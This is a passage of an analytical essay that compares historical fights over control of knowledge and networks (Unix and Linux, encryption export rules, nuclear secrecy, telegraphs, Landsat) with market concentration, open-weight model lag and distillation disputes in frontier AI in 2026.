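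Volunteers could build this rival for reasons that would not have applied to a satellite. A computer that could run Unix cost roughly $50,000 to $150,000 in 1977, according to Cole, but by 1991 a capable personal computer cost a few thousand dollars, and many programmers already owned one. The GNU tools were free, and the internet carried new versions at almost no cost. The work also split into small pieces, so someone who needed Linux to support a particular printer could write that part and leave the rest to others. Spinellis counted 973 contributors to Unix and its Berkeley descendants over 44 years, and 18,465 to the Linux core since 1991.

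Once Linux became useful to business, companies such as IBM and Intel paid many of those authors to improve it, because sharing the cost of one system was cheaper than each writing its own. The licence made this safer because no competitor could distribute a closed version of the shared work. But the licence requires companies to share their source code only when they distribute the software, so a company that runs a modified Linux on its own servers can keep its changes secret while selling access to the result.

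### Encryption as a munition

A similar contest arose over strong encryption, which the United States government treated as a weapon. Companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on these decisions and wanted foreigners to use ciphers that it could break.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this, public-key encryption. Each person has a pair of linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key can unlock it. The next year three MIT researchers found a practical method, based on the difficulty of working out two large prime numbers from their product.

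An NSA employee wrote to the engineers' professional society in 1977 to warn that publishing such work might break the arms export rules. The researchers published anyway. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had already discovered the same methods but kept them secret until 1997. The secrecy delayed recognition of their work but did not stop others from finding the idea within a few years.

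In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Customs officials investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the entire program as a book, because the export rules did not restrict printed matter. Supporters in Europe later scanned a legally exported printed edition back into a computer.

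In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed another approach, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each chip's key with the government, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Using the chip was voluntary, and few companies wanted it. Foreign buyers had no reason to trust it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Labs showed that a user could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. The government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

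The export rules lasted longer because they constrained companies that wanted to sell one product worldwide. In the mid-1990s American companies could generally export encryption software only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break one of these keys, from the Netscape web browser, in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key was far too hard for anyone to break.

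### Who changed the encryption rules

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, and an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did, so Bernstein never won a final ruling from a higher court.

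Meanwhile Clinton had taken commercial encryption off the arms list and put it under the Commerce Department, which used export law against Anthropic's models in 2026. The transfer in late 1996 let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In January 2000 the department let them export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. People who published open source encryption only had to notify the government.

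Software companies probably did the most to get the export controls relaxed. They were losing sales to foreign rivals that could offer strong encryption, and online shops needed it to protect payments. By 1999 a majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The FBI and NSA still objected, but they could not explain how American export rules would keep strong encryption from people who could download it elsewhere. Bernstein's lawsuit added the risk that a court would strike down the whole system. Zimmermann had shown that the controls leaked, but it took nine more years and lobbying by companies to change them.

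American companies still could not sell encryption products to countries under US embargo, and they needed licences for some sales to foreign governments. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into accepting the weak keys that the old rules had required in the 1990s, and that breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing.

### Nuclear information and nuclear material

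The US government claimed far more control over nuclear knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new civilian commission owned all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. The Act also restricted all information about making weapons or fissile material, whoever discovered it. Lawyers describe this information as "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The maximum penalty for sharing it with intent to harm the United States was death.

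The state monopoly on the nuclear industry lasted eight years. Britain and the Soviet Union were developing nuclear power, American companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower had promised in 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology. A second Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence and gave them access to some restricted information. Only the government could own the fuel for another ten years, until 1964.

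Nuclear weapon designs were hard to keep secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had produced a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

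None of those physicists or journalists could have built a bomb. More than four fifths of the wartime project's spending went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced fissile material, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. A country with a design still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and hard to hide.

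Libya bought centrifuge parts and bomb drawings from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but had not produced enriched uranium for a weapon when it abandoned its weapons programme in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

### A test for future cases

These histories suggest that control over knowledge tends to fail when outsiders can afford to copy it or work it out themselves, and to hold when they also need a scarce physical input, as advanced chips may prove to be for AI.

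| Knowledge | What an outsider needed to match it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | Sequencing machines and public grants | About two years from publication |
| Unix code | Programmers, published ideas and personal computers | About thirteen years after AT&T tightened its terms |
| Strong encryption | Published mathematics and a computer | Fifteen years from the first paper to PGP |
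| Nuclear weapons | A design and plants for fissile material | Four years for the Soviet Union; no private group has managed it |

This idea can be tested. If the methods behind a useful piece of knowledge are public, and ordinary companies, universities or volunteers can afford to reproduce it, a free equivalent should appear within about fifteen years. If reproducing it takes materials or industrial facilities that only a few suppliers can provide, only states or very large organisations should succeed. A small group building a nuclear bomb from public documents would be evidence against the idea, as would a widely wanted program that nobody managed to replace.

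As the table shows, the American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than AT&T's hold on Unix, even though building a bomb required scarce inputs. That scarcity did not stop a rival superpower willing to spend whatever the bomb cost, but it did limit how many smaller countries could follow.

Politics also helped to contain nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and Sweden could have produced fissile material for bombs but chose not to, partly because of treaties and American protection. The scarcity of the material made inspection easier, since inspectors could measure it and visit the plants, but scarcity would not have been enough if dozens of rich countries had wanted the bomb.

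The genome case is only partly an example of cheap rebuilding. Congress had expected the Human Genome Project to cost about $3 billion, which no group of volunteers could have paid. Celera's exclusivity ended on time because public funders had committed to the project before the company existed, and because its sister company kept selling sequencing machines to their laboratories. If Congress had ended the project in 1998, customers might have paid Celera for much longer.

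Finally, a free equivalent does not always weaken the owner's control of the market. Microsoft's Windows remained on most of the world's desktop computers for decades after Linux became available, because people needed programs that ran only on Windows. Owners of hosted software have a further advantage over AT&T and Celera, because their customers never receive the program itself and so cannot copy it.

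## Which conditions drove each outcome?

Many industries besides telegraphs and satellites have moved between private and public control, and several scholars have looked for a pattern in these moves. Four of their theories are relevant to information infrastructure. Each has a plausible mechanism but fits poorly with at least one case already described.

### Wu's cycle from open to closed

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that American communications industries go through what he calls the Cycle. A new medium starts out open, and its pioneers have high hopes for it. Customers then tire of unreliable service, and established companies see a threat to their revenue. A powerful businessman takes control, often with federal help. The industry runs well for a time, but one company now decides who may use the medium, until a new invention starts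 the Cycle again. The American Prospect (2011) discusses Wu alongside Jonathan Zittrain, who argues that openness itself drives people away, because an open internet lets in viruses and people then choose safe devices that one company controls, such as the iPhone.

Wu's leading example of the Cycle, Theodore Vail's rebuilding of AT&T's monopoly, fits it less well than he suggests. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, point out that independent companies still had 45% of American telephone lines when AT&T signed the Kingsbury Commitment in 1913. AT&T's purchases of independent lines then fell sharply and did not recover until 1917. By then the market was nearly saturated, so the independents had to win customers from AT&T instead of signing up new ones, and many preferred to merge with it. The independents themselves came up with the rule that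 let AT&T buy lines if it sold an equal number. Vail got his monopoly partly because his rivals stopped resisting and Postmaster General Burleson encouraged mergers.

A reviewer of *The Master Switch* complains that Wu gives more weight to the decisions of powerful men than to market forces and economies of scale. Linux is harder to explain Wu's way, because it has been open since 1992 and its licence stops any businessman from closing it.

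### The transport cycle

*The Choice of Governance Structure in Public Transport*, by Reja and Talvitie, summarises a cycle that Gómez-Ibáñez and Meyer described in *Going Private* (1994). Small private operators start the service and then merge, and the government responds by controlling fares and franchises. Profits fall, owners withdraw their money and cut services, and the government takes over and pays a subsidy. Efficiency then declines, the subsidy becomes a burden, and after a long argument about fares and cuts the government privatises the service.

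Price control is the most important condition in this theory. Gwilliam's *Bus Transport; Is There a Regulatory Cycle?* gives the example of Dakar, where the Senegalese government would not let bus fares keep up with inflation. The state company's fleet shrank from 505 vehicles in 1987 to 200 in 1996. A private company took over in 2001 at the same fares, had fewer than 40 buses running by 2004, and later needed a subsidy too.

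Gwilliam, a former World Bank adviser, found a cyclical tendency in many countries but judged it "neither complete nor endless". Britain split its national bus company into more than fifty parts after 1985, and by 2000 five groups had over two thirds of the market. Local councils then started making agreements with the dominant operators. These arrangements looked much like the old system, although councils and operators now knew more about what competition could achieve.

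The British telegraph does not fit the theory, because nobody controlled the companies' prices before the state bought them. Merchants were angry because the companies had just raised prices. AT&T does not fit either, because public commissions controlled its prices for decades without ruining it. They let prices rise with costs. Regulation seems to cause the decline only where the regulator holds prices below the cost of the service.

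### Nationalising in a boom

*Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (Chang, Hevia and Loayza, 2010) models countries that depend on oil, gas or minerals. In the model, private owners pay people according to what they produce, so people work harder and incomes become less equal. People expect a government that owns the resource to share out the income evenly, whatever it promised beforehand, so they make less effort. Private ownership is better for the country when the resource's price is low, because the country needs the efficiency. When the price is high, private owners collect most of the windfall, and above some threshold price the country does better to nationalise.

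Bolivia has gone through the cycle of foreign investment and nationalisation more than once. The government confiscated Standard Oil's holdings in 1937 and invited foreign companies back in the 1950s. Gulf Oil then found new reserves and made large profits, and in 1969 a military ruler nationalised its business for $78 million, a fraction of its value.

Later events supported the model. *The Cyclical Phenomenon of Resource Nationalism in Latin America* describes a wave of nationalisations and forced renegotiations during the oil boom of 2002 to 2012, and a return to private investment after prices fell in 2014. Chang and colleagues published their model before prices fell, so they could not have fitted it to the return of private investment.

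In Landsat's case, by contrast, Congress ended EOSAT's commercial regime because sales were too small to pay for new satellites. There was no windfall for anyone to resent. The model probably applies best where a private owner is visibly making a fortune from something the public thinks of as its own.

### Security and local politics

In *Private and Public Enterprise in Europe*, a study of railways, energy and telecommunications from 1830 to 1990, the economic historian Robert Millward argues that historians have exaggerated the role of socialism, and that technology and economics mostly drove the changes in these industries. Millward (2010), in *Public enterprise in the modern western world*, adds that governments usually dealt with natural monopoly by regulating private companies. They took ownership for other reasons, above all to unify or defend the country and, later, to speed up growth.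 In the towns, shopkeepers and businessmen on the councils set up municipal gas and water works, often before any socialists campaigned for them.

The British purchase of the telegraph in 1870 fits the part of Millward's theory about businessmen but not the part about defence, since the armed forces had no share in the campaign. American governments did have a security motive, and they acted on it twice without keeping the wires. Congress gave President Lincoln the power to seize telegraph lines in 1862, with *An Act to authorize the President of the United States*, and gave President Wilson a similar power in 1918. Millward answers that European states had potentially hostile neighbours and each wanted its own network, whereas the United States was one huge country with no internal borders to defend. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to apply outside Europe.

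### Coding the cases

The table below takes each arrangement as a separate row, so a history that changed direction appears more than once. The answers on the six drivers describe the five years before the arrangement began, and they follow these rules:

- **Outcome:** the access test set out earlier, with a looser condition on price. An ordinary household must have been able to afford occasional use, such as one telegram or a call from a public telephone. Almost every new technology would otherwise count as enclosed for its first few decades.
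- **Years:** the time until the owner or the main terms of access changed. A plus sign marks arrangements still in force in December 2026.
- **Costly rival:** yes if nobody had built a comparable service without government money.
- **Easy to copy:** yes if people who received it could duplicate it for others at trivial cost.
- **Security:** yes if officials or legislators cited defence or intelligence as a reason to control it.
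- **Organised users:** yes if people or companies that depended on it had campaigned together for different terms.
- **Crisis:** yes if those who made the change cited a war or a shortage of public money.
- **Legal lever:** yes if the government could already change the owner or the terms through an existing law, licence, grant or contract, or because it owned the equipment.

| Arrangement and first year | Outcome | Years | Costly rival | Easy to copy | Security | Organised users | Crisis | Legal lever |
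|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union's telegraph, 1866 | Enclosed by price | 44 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Nuclear material, 1946 | Enclosed | 80+ | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Encryption under export control, 1976 | Enclosed | 24 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AT&T's Unix code, 1979 | Enclosed | 13 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Landsat under EOSAT, 1985 | Enclosed by price | 7 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
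| Celera's gene data, 2001 | Enclosed | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| British state telegraph, 1870 | Public | 111 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| British state telephone, 1912 | Public | 69 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| AT&T under regulation, 1913 | Public | 70 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Landsat under federal agencies, 1992 | Public | 34+ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
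| Linux, 1992 | Public | 34+ | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Company filings, 1995 | Public | 31+ | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Encryption after the controls, 2000 | Public | 26+ | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The public human genome, 2003 | Public | 23+ | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| British telephone companies under licence, 1880 | Unstable middle | 31 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
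| American wires under Burleson, 1918 | Temporary middle | 1 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Private internet backbone, 1995 | Settled mix | 31+ | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Some of these answers are open to dispute. Western Union counts as enclosed because the historian Richard R. John describes its telegraph as a specialist service for business until 1910. The second Landsat row starts in 1992 because that year's Act set the direction of policy, although the images became free only in 2008. For AT&T, the organised users were independent telephone companies that needed its long-distance lines, and the legal lever was competition law. The British telephone companies count as an unstable middle because the state changed their position in 1892 and again at the end of 1911, just inside the twenty-year window suggested for networks of long-lived equipment.

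### What separates the outcomes

| Driver | Enclosed (6 rows) | Public (8 rows) | Middle or mix (3 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly rival | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Easy to copy | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Security | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Organised users | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Crisis | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal lever | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The presence of organised users distinguishes public from enclosed access better than any other condition in the table. They were present before all eight public arrangements but before only one enclosure, Celera's. Part of this difference comes from timing, because users rarely campaign against terms that nobody has imposed yet. An enclosure that comes first in its history will therefore usually be marked "no" for this condition. The public arrangements mostly came later, after somebody had been shut out or overcharged.

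Ease of copying is a poor predictor of whether a service becomes enclosed but a good predictor of how long the enclosure lasts. The four enclosures of copyable things lasted 2, 7, 13 and 24 years. Outsiders ended three of them by producing a free equivalent, and the fourth, EOSAT's, ended for lack of money. Among things that are harder to copy, Western Union's enclosure lasted 44 years, and nuclear material has stayed under state control for 80.

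Security interests, crises and legal levers appear under all three outcomes. Security interests can restrict access or widen it. They led the US government to tightly control nuclear material in 1946, but in 1992 they helped make Landsat images cheaper, because the armed forces wanted maps they could share with allies. Much depends on whether the military cares more about giving allies access or about keeping it from enemies.

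The combination of organised users and a legal lever is more informative than either alone. Of the seven arrangements that had both, six are public and one is a settled mix. In four cases the government had a legal lever but no organised users were pressing it to act. Three of these ended in enclosure, and the fourth was the British telephone licences. Officials who have power over a service and hear no complaints from its users seem more likely to restrict or sell it than to open it up.

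Natural monopoly is a surprisingly poor predictor of the outcome. Only five rows are cases where nobody had managed to build a rival without government money, and their outcomes are split between enclosed and public. Britain bought its telegraph companies while three of them were competing. This agrees with Millward's view that natural monopoly was not the usual reason for public ownership.

### How long mixed arrangements last

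AT&T shows that a mixed arrangement can be stable. Private shareholders owned it, public commissions controlled its prices, and the arrangement lasted seven decades, apart from the year Burleson ran the company for the federal government. It was not an isolated case. According to the economist Eli Noam, for almost a century the normal telephone system worldwide was a single network with a monopoly operator, though in most countries the state ran it. Millward lists European companies with both private and public owners, including BP, in which the British government held shares from 1914 to 1987.

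AT&T's household customers saw few basic changes before 1984. The terms for companies that wanted to compete with it or connect to it changed more often, including in 1913, in 1917 with the rule on trading lines, and in 1921 when Congress made mergers easier. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission, which had regulated interstate telephone service since 1934, sided with AT&T against the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private. A court overruled the commission a year later, and courts did so again in 1977 and 1978 in favour of MCI, a long-distance rival. For would-be competitors, the settled period lasted about 35 years, from the 1921 law to the Hush-A-Phone dispute.

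Unlike ordinary customers of a private company, AT&T's customers also had state commissions that set local rates and heard complaints. The Kingsbury Commitment did not provide this protection because, as Decherney and colleagues note, it did not cover retail service. The table classes AT&T as public because it could not simply withdraw service. Under the strict price test, it would count as enclosed until just after the Second World War, when telephones reached half of American households. Neither classification makes it a middle case. The claim that mixtures are unstable is therefore wrong if it means private ownership under public control, though it may still be right about access that someone can revoke.

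Only three rows bear on revocable access, and they lasted 1 year, 31 years, and 31 years so far. The two that ended had an end date from the beginning, since Burleson's control was to stop with the war and the British telephone companies' licence was for a fixed term. The private backbone, which is still in place, has no end date. American rules on how carriers must treat internet traffic changed several times between 2015 and 2025, but mostly because the party in power changed, which the test does not count as instability. An arrangement that few people would have designed can last a long time if no expiry date forces a decision.

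### How far to trust the table

The seventeen rows are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from eleven histories, and three of the rows are British and most of the others American. The histories were not independent either. According to *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2015), Britain's purchase of its telegraphs in 1870 gave American reformers a rallying point and an argument. Britain's recent takeover of its telephones also influenced the American decision of 1918. *All for a good lost clause*, a Times Higher Education review of a history of British utilities, describes the country moving its networks as a group from competition to regulation, nationalisation and finally privatisation. If a political shift moved several industries at once, counting each industry as a separate test exaggerates the evidence.

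The choice of cases is probably the worst problem. Historians write about the British telegraph and Landsat because control of them changed. Bloomberg has sold financial data through its own terminals since the early 1980s, and no government has tried to take them over or open them to the public, so historians have no change of control to write about. A table with more such services would include more long enclosures, and organised users might look less powerful. The durations given for arrangements still running are also too short, because those arrangements have not ended.

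Six yes-or-no drivers allow 64 combinations, and these rows contain 15 of them, so few pairs of rows offer the comparison an experiment would require, in which only one driver differs. Two pairs that do are encryption before and after 2000, and Unix and Linux. In both pairs, the public arrangement had organised users and the enclosed one did not, but two pairs are weak evidence. AT&T under regulation and the private backbone have the same six answers but different outcomes. Something outside the table must explain the difference, most likely whether officials attached a duty to serve when they had the chance.

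Hindsight affects the answers too. Anyone who fills in the table knows how each story ended, which makes it easy to find organised users in the cases where users won. It would be better to use coders who did not know the result and give them only documents written before each decision, but this is hard to arrange for events as famous as the break-up of AT&T.

Researchers on natural resources have a larger sample, because they can include countries that never nationalised anything. Chang and colleagues cite an oil industry study covering 161 countries from 1960 to 2002, which found more nationalisations when oil prices were high and institutions were weak. Even with that much data, its finding on whether democracies nationalise more often than dictatorships conflicts with that of a separate study of minerals.

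### Recoding one case

The most useful result is that access has never been enclosed where organised users and a legal lever were both present, but the Western Union case shows how little it takes to upset it. Western Union's row starts in 1866, when the company absorbed its main rivals. Both conditions are marked "no" because, in the five years before that, there was no campaign for a postal telegraph and the government had no power to buy the lines in peacetime.

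That July, though, the U.S. Congress gave the government the right to buy the telegraph lines after five years. That makes 1871 an equally sensible starting date, especially as President Grant asked Congress to act that year. A campaign for government purchase also existed by then, and its supporters kept introducing bills for decades.

If the row starts in 1871 and the campaigners count as organised users, both answers become "yes", and the number of arrangements with both conditions rises from seven to eight. The added arrangement stayed enclosed for another 39 years. The pattern is then a strong tendency with a large exception, which occurred in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

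The American campaigners probably had less support from business than Britain's did, which could reconcile their defeat with the original result. But this explanation adds a seventh driver, the influence of the users, and the only evidence that the American campaigners lacked influence is that they lost.

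## Do those conditions hold for frontier AI?

The historical cases were sorted by six conditions: the cost of building a rival, ease of copying, a state security interest, organised users, a crisis and a legal lever. For frontier AI, as of early December 2026, there is good evidence on cost, copying and security, but much less on users and crises.

### The cost of a second supplier

By 2026, companies were spending $102.5 billion a year on developing AI models, according to an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reported in a Chinese business newspaper (Yue, 2026, *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion*). That figure covers the whole industry and doesn't show what a single model costs, but a newcomer has to compete with companies whose budgets probably run to tens of billions.

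Korinek and Vipra (2024) left open whether training costs would grow faster than the market, which would push it towards a single supplier. Training costs probably did not outgrow the market over the past year. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts business spending on using AI at an annual rate of $177 billion in September, 5.4 times the rate a year earlier. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The comparison is rough because the new chips are used to serve customers as well as to train models.

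Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took about $122.7 billion of the business spending, a fifth more than the whole industry spent on development. They must also pay to run the models, but they earn money from household subscriptions too. The market seems able to support a few frontier suppliers, but probably not dozens.

At least three private companies already have frontier models. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's general index of model ability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. By the rule used for the historical cases, a rival does not count as costly, because companies have built comparable models without government money.

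### Where the 88% figure comes from

People often say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of American companies' AI use. The number comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), published by Menlo Ventures. They asked about 500 decision-makers at American companies how much of their AI work each model did, weighted the answers by the scale of each company's AI applications and checked the results against published accounts. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

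The report describes the 88% as usage, but according to a footnote, the shares approximate spending. They cover only models that companies reach through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and exclude chatbot subscriptions. Menlo Ventures is also an investor in Anthropic, which had the largest share.

By September 2026 the three providers' combined share had risen to 95%, with Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, and American competition authorities treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These three companies alone contributed about 2,770 in 2025 and 4,070 in 2026.

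Customers do switch, though. OpenAI had half of this market in 2023, and Google lost more than half of its share in the past year. These swings suggest that lock-in has been weak so far, at least for large customers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues, however, that providers lock in software developers, citing a change to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 service that forced hundreds of applications into costly rewrites.

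### What a crash would leave behind

Some people expect AI spending to end in a crash, as spending on railways and fibre-optic cable did. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, points out that investors lost money in those crashes but the tracks and cables remained useful. Railway tracks laid in the 1880s were still useful in the 1920s, and much of the fibre laid in the 1990s still carries internet traffic. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips last only one to three years before they wear out or newer ones overtake them. A newcomer could not buy a bankrupt company's chips cheaply and catch up, so only the richest companies would survive.

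He also argues that AI companies can keep more of the gains than railways could. Railways charged by weight and distance, eventually had their rates capped, and knew little about their customers' farms. An AI company can see which uses of its model are succeeding and launch a competing product.

The argument about chips is convincing for training a frontier model but weaker for running one. Old chips can still run published weights, though they use more electricity for the same work, and a glut would make them cheap. Kshirsagar allows for this, suggesting that open-weight research might be the lasting asset that a crash leaves behind.

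### Measuring the open-weight lag

Customers of a closed model never receive a copy of it, so the copying test used for the historical cases fits poorly. A more useful measure is the open-weight lag, the time by which the best downloadable model trails the best closed one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. It measures each open model's lag as the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a model Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

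Epoch AI, which compares scores on its own general index, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*) and at four months for the first part of 2026.

Open models take longer to match closed ones in hacking skills. The best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

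*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

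The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared them on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The most likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on public questions.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
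|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and a simulated attack | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
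| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

These figures exclude models that companies have built but not announced. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A constant lag in months does not mean a constant gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they could finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The length of the longest tasks closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is four fifths of that doubling time, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could.

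Suppose the best closed model can do a 12-hour task. An open model 4.4 months behind can do one of about 7 hours, a gap of 5 hours. If both trends continue for a year, the closed model reaches about 54 hours and the open one about 31. The lag is still 4.4 months, but the gap has grown to 23 hours. If the task length closed models can handle started doubling twice as fast, the same lag would mean they could do tasks three times as long as open models could.

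Mozilla's figures also show open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would catch up in about eleven months, but such a short record is poor evidence for a forecast. Raschka's December figures show no sign that the gap has closed.

The same lag can therefore be acceptable to some people and not others. Someone who wants help with a letter will hardly notice a four-month lag, but it might do serious harm to a security team defending a bank against attackers with newer models.

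### Does the open-weight lag make access public?

Under the test set out earlier, access is public if two publishers answerable to different governments have released weights no more than six months behind the frontier. On Raschka's figures, the United States passed on 3 December with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, provided their licences let other companies host them. But Amazon had published Ergo only two days earlier, and Anthropic had reached the same level with Fable 5 on 9 June, so the country will fail again on 9 December unless another American publisher releases a better open-weight model.

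Those few days probably understate the lag, because the test counts models that a developer has disclosed but not put on sale, while Raschka counts only models on sale. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April, was probably already as good as Ergo. If so, Ergo was about eight months behind when it came out, and the United States still belongs in the unstable middle, but by only about two months.

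### Distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

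According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

The timing favours the more cautious view. At the start of September, Anthropic released the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, and Moonshot was selling Kimi by 23 October. Seven weeks is very little time to collect a rival's answers, train on them, test the result and launch it, so Moonshot probably had most of the ability before Anthropic's release. Moonshot could still have learned a lot from earlier American models.

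A company can distill only models it can access. If American developers reserve their best models for approved users, Chinese developers can no longer distill those models, and their lag could grow even if their own skill does not change.

### Who publishes weights, and why

American companies that pay for open models mostly pay for Chinese ones. Yue reports that Chinese models received 89% of spending on open models in Menlo Ventures' latest survey, including 61% for Kimi alone. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, received 7%. Open models handle 19% of the text that companies process with AI but receive only 4% of the spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with about $0.70 for closed models.

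Giving weights away can make commercial sense. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot also keeps a head start over those hosts. It began selling access to K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

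Companies that sell computing have a different motive. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of organisations run their own models instead of renting from three providers. Amazon rents out computers and can earn money from an open model no matter who made it. These motives are fairly durable because they don't depend on anyone's commitment to openness.

States' motives are less predictable. The House committee considers open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and believes Chinese companies have already begun to charge for that dependence. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. In October Beijing proposed new export controls on AI.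 Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argued that month that China's strongest models were unlikely to stay downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases, not that it was about to.

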